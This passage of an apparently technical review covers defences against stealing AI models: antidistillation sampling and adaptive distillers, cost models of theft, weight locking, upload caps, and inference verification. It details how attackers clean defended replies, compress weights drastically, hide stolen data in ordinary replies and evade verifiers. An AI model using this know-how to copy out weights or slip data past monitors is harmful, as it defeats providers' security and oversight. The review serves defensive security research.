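Even passive attackers can vary in skill. Dao and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues both tested antidistillation sampling with the same teacher and student models on the same benchmark. Dao's passive student reached 50% when the teacher's accuracy was 79%, while Allouah's reached only 34% with a slightly better teacher. This gap is nearly as large as the gain from adapting, and different training settings or ways of scoring answers may explain it.

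### Adding abilities one at a time

Libon and colleagues ask which of an attacker's abilities cause the damage. Their threat model specifies the query and data budgets and the interface, which covers what a user can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to a reply before returning it, and what comes back besides text. The threat model doesn't limit local computing, so an attacker who trains on replies without processing them first is weaker than it allows. In their retest of antidistillation sampling, all five settings left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

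Local cleaning made the largest difference for the least effort. Deleting the repetition alone recovered much of the loss. The best method also used an outside language model to mark more tokens for deletion, but didn't let it add any text. The student then lost about one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost, compared with about two in the original test. Having the student model rewrite the replies gave similar results at these settings. Discarding replies with wrong answers helped only slightly, and filtering out unlikely tokens after deleting the repetition made the student worse. Part of an attacker's skill is knowing which of these methods to use, or being able to try them all and compare.

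With a fixed number of calls, asking again about problems the teacher got wrong made almost no difference, because the attacker had to leave out other problems. The student improved steadily as the query budget grew. One extra input option, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, added about 5 points at every query budget. It made the teacher's next-token predictions more confident, so the defence had fewer places to act. With this option and the larger budgets, the student recovered almost fully at all five settings, not only the three mildest.

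A tester still has to decide how many calls to allow. Libon and colleagues suggest considering what the attacker would pay to train a comparable model itself, and they also propose a measure based on honest customers, the *matched-utility budget*. A defence that makes the teacher wrong more often forces honest users to ask again, and an attacker can reasonably make as many calls per problem as they do:

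$$Q = D \times (\text{average number of calls an honest user needs for a correct answer})$$

Here $Q$ is the query budget and $D$ is the number of distinct problems. Suppose a defended teacher is right 95% of the time on half the problems and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. An honest user needs about 1.05 calls per problem in the first half and 2.2 in the second, or about 1.6 on average. For the 5,231 problems in the retest, the attacker would get roughly 8,600 calls.

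This rule is appealing because a provider cannot gain by strengthening the defence without limit, since every increase that hurts customers also gives the attacker more calls. At the stronger of the five settings, Libon and colleagues estimate that a student with this budget recovers almost all of its accuracy. They interpolated the estimate between the budgets they had tested. They also counted only problems that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, which was over 90% of them, so the true budget would be larger.

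The rule assumes that honest users notice a wrong answer and ask again, but many could not. It is also of little use for a defence that alters replies only for suspected thieves, like the one in *Antidistillation is Cheap*. If the detector works, honest users need no extra calls, so the rule gives the attacker none.

### Training after the theft

All of these tests measure the student right after it learns from the replies, but a company that wants a good model would probably keep training it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added a round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In most of their comparisons, reinforcement learning alone worked better than distillation alone, and the two together worked best.

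They then applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Straight after distillation, the students of the defended teachers did worse than the student of the undefended teacher. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared at the two lower strengths, and those students also did better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The gap remained at the highest strength, where the teacher's replies were too poor to be much use to anyone.

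A likely explanation is that the two kinds of training have different effects. In the same study, distillation increased the share of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it solve them more reliably. If a defence mainly makes the student less reliable, reinforcement learning can repair the damage, so testing the student on single attempts before that stage would overstate the protection.

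This also matters for removing reasoning, the one defence that worked in *DistillGuard*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a milder version, showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model write out plausible full reasoning from the summaries and final answers, then trained a student on the result. After distillation alone, this student did worse than one trained on the original reasoning, but after reinforcement learning the two were about equal on the harder problems. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. Returning only final answers would give a thief less information, but customers would lose whatever they gain from the summaries.

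### Small students and school mathematics

None of these tests used an attacker nearly as capable as a provider. The student models had between half a billion and 8 billion weights, and Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources for reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion. All the tests with adaptive attackers used school or competition mathematics, where an attacker can easily check a final answer. *DistillGuard* also covered programming and conversation, but only with a passive attacker.

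Tests with small student models may greatly understate how much an attacker could extract from a strong teacher. Allouah and colleagues trained their 3-billion-weight student on reasoning from three commercial models, and it scored 52 to 55% on GSM8K. The same student had scored 57% with the much weaker 7-billion-weight teacher. The replies differed in form, which may explain part of this result, but the student's size probably limited its score. A provider's staff would start from a far better model, and how much more they could extract is unknown.

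*Antidistillation is Cheap* compares four passive students in a small test on GSM8K. Its defence lowered the accuracy of three by about 9 to 11%, and that of the fourth, a newer and stronger model, by 6 to 7%. The difference may be particular to that model, but it is consistent with better-equipped attackers losing less to this kind of defence.

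## Assuming the attacker has as much computing power and data

The attackers in these tests trained small student models on modest budgets. An attacker with as much computing power, data and skill as the provider could train a comparable model itself, so it is not obvious why it would steal one or what any defence could achieve against it.

### When theft pays

A firm that can afford to build a model may still steal one because stealing is cheaper. If the firm cares only about money, theft pays when

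$$C_{\text{steal}}+C_{\text{use}}+p\,F\;<\;C_{\text{build}}$$

$C_{\text{steal}}$ is the cost of obtaining the model's outputs or weights, which covers calls, prompts and accounts for distillation, or a break-in for weight exfiltration. $C_{\text{use}}$ is the cost of making what was stolen usable, for example by training the student. $p$ is the chance of getting caught, and $F$ is the resulting loss from fines, closed accounts and lost customers. $C_{\text{build}}$ is the cost of building a model, which may be much lower for one as good as a distilled student than for one as good as the teacher.

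Take some invented round numbers. Building the model would cost $100 million. The thief can distil it for $2 million in prompts and calls and $5 million in training, with a 10% chance of a $30 million penalty, which adds an expected $3 million. Theft costs $10 million in total and saves $90 million. Now the provider adopts a defence that makes the thief buy ten times as many replies. Theft costs $28 million and still pays easily. To make it stop paying, a defence would have to add $90 million, and anything stronger would be wasted on this attacker, who would simply build the model. Its outlay is whichever is smaller:

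$$\min\big(C_{\text{steal}}+C_{\text{use}}+p\,F,\;\;C_{\text{build}}\big)$$

Stealing a model can still be worthwhile for an attacker with as much computing power and data as the provider, if theft costs less than building one. A defence can at most raise the cost of theft to the cost of building. No defence can stop this attacker from eventually having such a model, because the attacker can build one.

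A poorer firm with only $20 million could afford to steal the model if it were undefended, but could not afford to steal the defended model or build its own. The defence would therefore stop this firm, whereas it would add $18 million to a matched attacker's costs.

The cap also affects what counts as a successful theft. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) count a theft as successful only if the thief's model becomes more accurate than it could have been without the victim. This standard suits a thief with little data, but a matched attacker could reach the provider's accuracy alone, so distillation would almost never succeed and even a weak defence would look perfect. If success only required a comparable model, no defence would appear to work, because the attacker could train one without stealing anything. Comparing costs avoids both problems.

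*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison with an *excludability ratio*, the computation needed to reproduce a model divided by the computation needed to train it. The paper studies models that many strangers train together, each holding only some of the layers. A participant could collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent this, the software regularly multiplies the weights on one side of each boundary between parts by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse. The two matrices cancel out when the parts come from the same moment, but parts from different moments no longer work together.

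Repairing a mismatched set by further training took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. If computing is roughly proportional to tokens, theft saved at most 40% of the computing, which is close to the cap. However, the models had only about half a billion and one billion weights, and a better repair method would lower the 60% figure.

Copying can also take far less computing than that. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes a general-purpose model of networks (items joined by links) that took 56 GPU-hours to train. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training. Training a smaller copy that closely imitated the model took about five minutes, or 0.15% of that time, not counting the queries. Putting stolen weights to use can also take little computing. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and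 colleagues (2026) restored compressed weights with far less computing than training from scratch would take.

### Raising the price of each query

An early defence raised $C_{\text{steal}}$ directly. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) made the user's computer solve a puzzle before the provider released an answer. The computer has to find characters that, when added to a given message, make the message's hash (a fixed-length string computed from it) begin with $k$ zeros. It can only do this by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, while the provider can check a solution in one step.

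The puzzles get harder as a user's queries reveal more about the training data. To estimate how much a query reveals, the provider trains 50 to 250 models on parts of that data and measures how much they disagree about the answer. It then compares the user's running total with a typical customer's and uses the difference to set how long the puzzles take to solve.

Dziedzic and colleagues reported that the puzzles could make an attack take about 100 times as long, while ordinary users waited at most twice as long. The slowdown depended heavily on the attacker's data. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who sent 9,000 pictures from a related set saw its time rise from 148 seconds to more than six and a half hours, and its copy was 64% accurate. Another attacker sent 8,000 pictures of the right kind and used another 8,000 without labels. Its copy was 92% accurate, and its time rose by only 24%, from 132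 seconds to 163, compared with 23% for an ordinary customer.

An attacker with the provider's data would therefore spend about as long on the puzzles as a customer does. Even the six and a half hours would hardly hinder an attacker with a cluster, who could spread the puzzles over thousands of machines. This kind of defence mostly hinders attackers who have neither data nor computing power.

Stealing a language model requires a supply of good prompts, just as stealing an image model requires suitable pictures. Libon and colleagues point out that such prompts are expensive to produce at scale, and that their cost grows very differently from the cost of extra calls. But their budgets leave out the attacker's own computing. If computing were free, building a model would cost almost nothing too, so these budgets can't be used to judge whether theft is worth the money.

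### A lock with a stated limit

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) includes the cap in its threat model. It considers a provider that publishes a model's weights for anyone to run but wants to make fine-tuning expensive. An attacker who wants to adapt these published weights is in much the same position as one who wants to adapt stolen ones.

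Call the original model $f$ and the locked one $g$. The cost of bringing a model to performance $p$ on a task $\mathcal{T}$ is that of the cheapest method that works, including any trial and error needed to find the right settings. The lock has a *locking factor* of $\kappa$, a number greater than 1, if for every task and every level of performance

$$C_{\mathcal{T}}(g\to p)\;\ge\;\kappa\; C_{\mathcal{T}}(f\to p)$$

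and if the locked model is almost as good as the original on every task before any fine-tuning. With $\kappa=10$, a job that takes 100 GPU-hours on the original takes at least 1,000 on the locked model. The definition sets no limit on what the provider spends on locking, since it pays only once.

The attacker has the published weights and knows the locking method but not its private details. Its budget must be far below the cost of *pretraining* an equivalent model (the long first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) or of distilling one from the locked model's outputs. Sakamoto and colleagues say that no defence can withstand an attacker with that much to spend, so an attacker who matches the provider's resources is outside their threat model.

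The same reasoning puts a ceiling on $\kappa$. An attacker can always rebuild an unlocked model at some cost $C_{\text{rebuild}}$ and fine-tune that instead, so

$$\kappa\;\le\;1+\frac{C_{\text{rebuild}}}{C_{\mathcal{T}}(f\to p)}$$

If rebuilding costs as much as 50 fine-tuning jobs, no lock can make one such job more than 51 times as expensive.

To lock a language model, the provider replaces the MLP in each layer, a block that does much of the computation, with a chain of about 140 very thin layers. Each chain is trained to compute the same function as the MLP with about the same number of weights. A computer running the model can discard each intermediate result after using it, but training needs those results again to work out how to change each weight, so longer chains take more memory to train. An attacker can save memory by discarding the results and recomputing them, which adds about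 a third to the arithmetic. The chains also make training with standard settings less stable.

The table shows how much fine-tuning the locked model needed, relative to the unlocked one, to reach the same result. Qwen3 is a family of freely available models, and Sakamoto and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model themselves.

| Model and task | Text or steps needed | GPU time, unoptimised software |
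|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights, Wikipedia text | 4.8× | 109× |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights, Wikipedia text | 10.0× | 189× |
| Own model, 8 billion weights, Wikipedia text | 2.4× | 40× |
| Own model, 8 billion weights, program code | 1.6× | 27× |
| Own model, 8 billion weights, judging sentiment | 0.9× | 15× |

The large figures for GPU time are upper bounds, because the unoptimised software also slowed down the locked model's ordinary running. For the Wikipedia tasks, the amount of arithmetic increased by factors of at least 6.4, 13.3 and 3.1. A matched attacker has engineers who could write faster software, so its GPU time would probably increase by factors closer to these. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that nobody can speed up training as much as running, because training moves far more data in and out of memory.

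Since $\kappa$ has to hold for every task, the weakest result matters most. In the sentiment task, the locked model needed no more training steps than the unlocked one, and the lock only made each step slower. On Wikipedia text, however, the locked models did not reach the unlocked models' best score at any setting tested.

Locking also reduced accuracy and speed for honest users. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 fell from 73.0% to 58.1% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long to read a prompt, depending on the prompt's length. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a small locking budget and to locking the model on text different from its pretraining text. Their own models lost at most 2.9 points on any test, but they already scored close to chance on MMLU, so their scores there could not fall much.

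An attacker can also reverse the locking procedure by training ordinary MLPs to replace the chains. On the smallest Qwen3, this took about as much compute as 50 fine-tuning runs, slightly more than locking had taken. That is too much for one task but could be worthwhile for an attacker who has many tasks or passes the unlocked model on to others.

It was also about a fifth of a compute-optimal pretraining budget, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount of training for a model of that size. Developers often train small models for much longer. Sakamoto and colleagues trained their own model of the same size on 140 billion tokens, roughly ten times what the estimate implies, so the share of their actual pretraining budget may be nearer 2%. The recovered model was still improving when the experiment stopped, so full recovery would take more compute. Even so, the most compute this lock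 could force an attacker to use seems to be far less than building the model would take.

### What raises and lowers the cap

Delay can make building a model cost much more than the chips and staff alone. Suppose each month without the model costs the firm in the earlier example $5 million in lost sales. If building takes twelve months and theft takes two, building costs $160 million and theft $20 million, so a defence can add up to $140 million to the cost of theft, instead of $90 million, before building becomes cheaper. This applies to a matched attacker too, because training takes time even for a firm that owns the chips. A defence that only slows the thief down therefore also has some value.

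Some of what goes into a model is hard to buy quickly at any price, such as private data or knowledge of which experiments failed. An attacker without these could have to spend several times as much as the provider did to build a model. In the locking experiments, for example, having the private text used for locking gave an attacker a steady but modest advantage. For the same spending on unlocking, an attacker with that text reached a perplexity of 15.2 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better), compared with 15.7 using cleaned public web text and 16.1 using raw web text.

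A matched attacker has, by definition, the data and know-how to build a model. This lowers its cost of building one, which lowers the cap. Testers who assume a matched attacker may therefore undervalue a defence that would matter a lot against an attacker without that data and know-how.

A shortage of chips can remove the cap altogether. A firm that cannot get enough chips cannot build the model at any price, so a good enough defence could keep it from having the model at all. Such a firm also has the strongest reason to distil, because distillation takes much less computing power than pretraining. A firm with plenty of chips would have to divert them from other work, so building the model costs it what that work would have earned. When chips are scarce, this may be more than their market price.

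The cap is the cost of the cheapest alternative to theft, which may not be building a model from scratch. It falls as training methods improve and free models get better. If a free model already does most of what the thief wants, the thief only has to build the rest.

### An attacker who cannot pretrain

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss used similar reasoning about misuse. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how much releasing the weights would add to what people could already do. They excluded attackers who could build such a model themselves, because those attackers would gain little from the release. Their assumed adversary had a budget of millions of dollars and could fine-tune expertly and collect specialised data, but lacked both the skill and the computing power to pretrain a comparable model.

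They compared the fine-tuned model with other freely available models and with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a free Chinese model, with web browsing. Targeted cybersecurity training raised the model's scores on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3.

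More computing power did not help much at this stage. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve results in biology. For the hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

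Most cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or misusing tools, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in these general skills. The attacks may still have been weaker than the best possible, since the training sets were small and the tools simple. Both gpt-oss and o3 are now well behind the leading models, so the scores are weak evidence about a release today.

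Unlike this attacker, one who can pretrain could restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI filtered out of the pretraining text, which Wallace and colleagues list as a possible source of further gains. One comparison suggests these gains might be small: gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on text without the same reduction in biology. But the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could achieve.

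According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests. METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods. One of its urgent requests was for OpenAI to state its assumptions about the attacker's computing power, expertise and data, which OpenAI did in the published study.

METR also noted a case that the stated limits exclude. A biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker might retrain the model extensively for its own purposes and then publish the new weights. People who could never have paid for that training would then have the result. Someone who unlocks a model and shares it also gives others access they might not have been able to pay for. When attackers can share models, the amount each can spend is therefore a poor guide to the capabilities they can obtain.

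## Assuming the attacker already controls the server that holds the weights

The definition of a matched attacker doesn't specify how much access the attacker has, so testers have to decide that separately. An intruder who takes over an inference server, a computer that runs the model for customers, can read the weights in its memory but still has to copy them out of the data centre. Several research groups assume the attacker already has this access and ask only how long the copying would take.

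### Why start after the break-in

Nobody can estimate the chance of a break-in with much confidence, because it depends on undiscovered software flaws, the honesty of staff and how much a government might spend. The size of the weights and the amount of data leaving a building are far easier to measure. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, points out that most of what spies steal is small, such as emails or source code, while the weights of a leading model are enormous. If the provider caps the total data that its inference servers can send out, and enforces the cap with equipment the intruder can't reach, then no intruder, however skilled, can copy the weights out faster than the cap allows, even with complete control of those servers.

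Under a cap of 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, an attacker would need at least ten days to send out weights of one terabyte (TB, or 1,000 GB). But the cap must also leave room for replies to customers. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB in size, so a cap that allowed this traffic would, on its own, delay the theft by only about one day. Both figures are rough. A reader of the post put the text at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day and the weights at 1 to 10 TB, so the ratio is uncertain but still somewhere around one.

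The upload limit is useful because it gives the provider's staff time to notice the theft and stop it. An attacker who can take everything quickly doesn't need to stay hidden, since the weights will be gone before anyone responds. Anthropic has adopted upload limits as part of its security.

Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to enter the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He later became somewhat less hopeful because providers were moving towards smaller models, which attackers can copy out faster. But models now write long reasoning that customers mostly don't receive, which helps the defence because providers send out less text for the same amount of computing.

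### Counting the days

Brown and colleagues consider a more cautious thief, who hides the stolen data inside ordinary replies to accounts that the thief controls. Their estimate has two parts:

$$T=\frac{M\,c}{E\,N\,s},\qquad P(\text{success})=(1-p)^{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of days the theft takes, $M$ is the size of the weights in bits, and $c$ is the fraction of that size left after compression. Each of the $N$ accounts receives $E$ bits of output per day, and a share $s$ of those bits can carry stolen data. The provider has a chance $p$ of discovering the theft on any given day.

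For a service that produces only text, they assume a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, so $M$ is $2.88\times10^{13}$ bits. Each account receives about ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. With $s$ at 0.1, the thief can move 4.8 billion bits a day, so stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With $p$ at 0.001, the chance of going unnoticed for that long is about 0.25%.

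If the attacker first compresses the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes about 188 days and the chance of success rises to 83%. The break-in, the accounts and the daily risk of discovery are the same with or without compression. The whole increase comes from assuming that the attacker can shrink a model drastically and then retrain it until it works again, much as the provider's own staff could. The formula has no separate term for this skill, which affects the result through $c$.

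The other inputs matter as much and are mostly guesses. If the daily chance of discovery were 1%, the compressed theft would succeed only 15% of the time. If each account also received 1.5 megabytes of images a day, the thief would have 51 times as much output to use and could send out even uncompressed weights in 118 days. An image service would then be less safe against a thief who had no compression than a text service would be against one who had excellent compression.

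Brown and colleagues also hold $p$ constant however much data the thief sends, although a thief who sends more would presumably be easier to notice. They list this as a limitation, along with the computation the thief would have to run on the provider's machines to compress the weights.

### How small a working model can get

Engineers normally compress a model so that it runs quickly or on cheaper chips. A thief can compress it much more, because the weights can be unpacked slowly after the theft. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2, a freely available model with 1.5 billion weights, and then trained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage. The table combines their scores on MMLU, the exam-style test, with the days and chances that the formula gives at each level of compression. A model of the same size with random weights scores 25.6.

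| Bits per weight | Days to steal 1.8 trillion weights | Chance of success | MMLU score of the 1.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 6,000 | 0.25% | 56.5 |
| 2.03 | 761 | 47% | 55.5 |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% | 54.9 |
| 0.58 | 218 | 80% | 48.4 |
| 0.5 (1/32 of the size) | 188 | 83% | not in this comparison |

The 188-day estimate assumes half a bit per weight, but the model had already lost 8 points at 0.58 bits. It lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits, so for a thief who wants a nearly intact model, 431 days and 65% fit the evidence better. The 65% is still far higher than 0.25%.

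It is uncertain whether a model a thousand times larger would compress as well. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress better, and estimate that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, could shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. At that level the theft would take 38 days. But they measured only the average difference between the original and compressed weights. They lacked the computing power to fully test the compressed Llama models, and a small average error can still ruin a model if it falls on important weights.

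The results for a model with 7 billion weights are less encouraging for the thief. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits per weight. But it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had, so a thief with more computing power might do much better.

A thief can get some of the necessary skill from published work. Brown and colleagues compared their method with AQLM, a published compression method. The smaller model did no better than guessing when AQLM compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, but it still scored 50.7 at 2.03 bits. On the larger model, the two methods were about equal at 2.26 bits and above. A thief who could only follow published work might therefore compress to about 2 bits and accept a somewhat worse model, with a 47% chance of success under the same assumptions. By this estimate, going from no compression to a published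 method helps the thief more than going from the published method to the best one in the paper.

### Three defences tested to different standards

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. One was to fine-tune the model, which made its weights 3 to 10% harder to compress. If the compressed file grows by the same percentage, the 188-day theft takes 6 to 19 days longer.

Another was a *moving-target* defence, in which the provider keeps transforming the weights so that pieces leaked at different times don't fit together. The random matrices of Long and colleagues work on the same principle. Brown and colleagues argue that a thief who simply collected mismatched pieces would eventually face the full cost of pretraining.

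They then assumed the thief knew the method. A standard calculation largely undoes the transformation, and they conclude that the defence is not enough by itself. They took one recovered layer from the 1.5-billion-weight model, put it into a smaller model, and got it working with only tens of training steps. Relearning all the layers at once was much harder, so it remains unclear how much work it would take to recover a whole model this way. Adding noise to the weights raised the calculation's error by nearly half and lowered the MMLU score by 6%, but they expect a sophisticated attacker to filter out that kind of noise.

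The last defence was a *watermark*, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy existed, so that the provider can trace a stolen model. Adding it takes a tenth of a second on one chip. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the pattern's bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the full record. Brown and colleagues single out the watermark as particularly attractive, saying that it is effective and takes little computation.

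They also state that they did not test the watermark against anyone trying to remove it. Their test was far milder than even an ordinary theft in their own scenario, where the thief compresses the weights to a small fraction of their size and then retrains the model. In the experiments, this retraining used up to a billion tokens, more than 800 times as much training as in the watermark test. Either compression or retraining might erase the watermark without the thief knowing it was there.

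The ranking of the three defences is unreliable because Brown and colleagues tested the moving-target defence against a thief who knew about it, but tested the watermark only against one who didn't. The moving-target defence would have looked close to perfect if the thief hadn't known about it, and the watermark might have failed if the thief had. A provider may still want the watermark because it adds so little overhead, but the published test can't show that it would outlast the others against a capable thief.

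### Compressing the replies

The provider can use compression too, shrinking customers' replies before they leave the building so that it can lower the cap. Greenblatt suggested placing a weaker model, one whose theft would do little harm, outside the secured servers to predict what the strong model will write. The strong model's server then has to send only enough bits to correct those predictions.

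Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of compressed weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would take up as much space as the weights. An early experiment with small models reached just below 1 bit per token.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far such compression can go. They compressed text from real chatbot conversations to 18% of its size with an ordinary small model as the predictor, and to 9% when they fine-tuned the predictor for the topic, without changing the words the customer receives. On mathematics and programming problems, asking the strong model to restate its answer briefly before compression reduced the size to 3 or 4%, without making the answers less accurate. For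 a provider with 1 TB of text a day and 1 TB of weights, compression to 9% would extend the guaranteed day to about 11 days, and compression to 3 or 4% would extend it to nearly a month.

A more extreme scheme sends only ten bits per reply. A small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, the strong model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. On problems that only the strong model got right, this corrected 23 to 72% of the small model's answers on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the small model's extra thinking. On algebra problems, it corrected 28.6% of its mistakes by answering its own questions, and 27.5% with the strong model's answers. Rinberg's post says the scheme is not ready for real use.

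The provider gets these savings whatever the thief's skill, but a thief who is good at compressing weights can cancel them. Suppose 1 TB of weights uses 16 bits per weight, and compressing the provider's text to 9% of its size lets the provider cap outgoing data at 90 GB a day. A thief who compresses the weights to 1.15 bits each has only 72 GB to move, which takes less than a day.

A thief who used the whole cap would also block customers' traffic, and customers would soon complain. A realistic theft would therefore be either short and obvious or long and hidden in normal traffic.

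### Checking replies against a trusted copy

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies long, hidden theft. The attacker has complete control of the inference server and can change any reply before it leaves, while an accomplice outside sends the prompts and receives the replies. The researchers want to limit how much information the two can pass between them, however clever their method, and hope to help providers move from the third to the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

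The method depends on the seed that the software uses to choose tokens at random. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens, but different chips round their arithmetic slightly differently, which occasionally changes which token is picked. In the paper's experiments, only about 2% of positions allowed more than one token for this reason. A dishonest server therefore can't hide much information in its output without departing from the expected text.

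A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of the replies. For each token it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce that token from that seed, using a method that *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. Tokens that score too low raise an alarm. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position $t$, then an attacker who avoids alarms can send at most

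$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \;\text{ bits.}$$

A position in a reply can carry one bit if the check accepts two tokens there, and no information if it accepts only one. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token reply carries at most 10 bits. Without checking, each token could carry about 17 bits, because the model has more than 100,000 tokens to choose from.

Checking takes fairly little compute. The verifier processes a finished reply in a single pass instead of generating it token by token, and it needs to check only a sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

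Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they limited the leak to less than 0.5% of the information the text could otherwise carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long.

That figure is relative to an attacker who could fill every bit of the outgoing text with stolen data. Ordinary filters would catch the resulting nonsense, and the attacker in Brown and colleagues' paper could use only a tenth of the bits. The slowdown relative to that attacker would be a few tens of times, though the two papers count the bits in a piece of text differently.

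### What the theorems assume

The most general of the three theorems uses a simple counting argument. Suppose the verifier accepts a reply of $\ell$ tokens only if an honest server would produce it from the given seed with a probability of at least $2^{-\ell\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most $2^{\ell\tau}$ different replies can pass. An attacker who tries to send $n$ random bits through one reply then has

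$$P(\text{no alarm and all bits correct})\;\le\;\frac{2^{\ell\tau}}{2^{n}}$$

With 500 tokens and a threshold of 0.1, the limit is 50 bits. An attacker who tries to send 60 bits has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. The proof holds for any level of skill or computing power, even if the accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities, so this is a rare case in which testers don't have to decide how capable the attacker is. The theorem also gives a limit on the false alarm rate, but at any useful threshold that limit is above 100%, so only experiments can show how often honest replies raise an alarm.

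The other two theorems give tighter limits under more assumptions. The accomplice must not know the seed, the seed must be longer than the reply, and positions with more than one acceptable token must occur independently of each other. In one of these theorems, the attacker can try only a limited number of alternative replies, which a provider could enforce by requiring the server to write at a minimum speed. If a share $p$ of positions has $q$ acceptable tokens, the limit per token is

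$$(p+\delta)\,\log_2 q$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. With $p=0.02$ and $q=2$, this is just over 0.02 bits.

In the last theorem, a trusted machine releases the random numbers one token at a time, so the attacker can't look ahead. The paper describes this as the strongest limit, but its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same values, which is much weaker. The formula probably contains an error. The proof describes an attacker who has no control over 98% of the tokens and doesn't know in advance which ones, which would give about 0.0003 bits.

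### What the guarantee leaves to trust

The defence works only if the attacker controls nothing beyond the inference server. The verification server must run as intended and must not leak anything itself. The logs must record every reply exactly as it was sent, but an intruder who also controlled the logging system could send one text and record another. It must be impossible to predict which replies the verifier will sample, and every outgoing message must answer an incoming one.

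The paper's main threat model lets outside attackers choose seeds, but an appendix contradicts this by requiring that no attacker can choose or influence them. The guarantee holds only under the appendix's requirement, because an attacker who can keep trying seeds can send information through the choice of seed while every token looks legitimate.

The measured leak also depends on the prompts. The theorem limits what an attacker can do with the acceptable tokens, but the 0.5% figure comes from counting those tokens in ordinary conversations. The attacker's accomplice would choose prompts that allow more acceptable tokens, and the authors say they don't know how much this would help. A provider could run the same count on its live traffic and look more closely at prompts with unusually high counts, which would make the estimate less dependent on the test set.

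The abstract and the list of contributions give false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of 100. The abstract puts the rate below $10^{-2}$, or one token in 100, while the list puts it at $10^{-2}$ *per cent*, or one token in 10,000. If errors are independent, more than 99% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one false alarm at the higher rate, and about 5% would at the lower rate. The lower rate is probably intended, since the charts show false alarms in per cent. It covers only tokens that the system labels "dangerous". The system can label up to another 0.5% of tokens "suspicious", a milder class that the provider may also have to review.

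The analysis doesn't cover side channels (signals such as the timing of replies), physical theft, stolen backups, or insiders who copy weights from the systems that staff use to develop the model. Distillation also needs separate defences, because it uses genuine replies. The experiments left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve. Some versions of it would give an attacker more opportunity to steal the weights.

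The guarantee also applies only to an attacker who wants to avoid alarms. An attacker who doesn't mind triggering them can send as much as the connection allows until somebody intervenes, so the provider still has to cap uploads or hold replies until the verifier has checked them.

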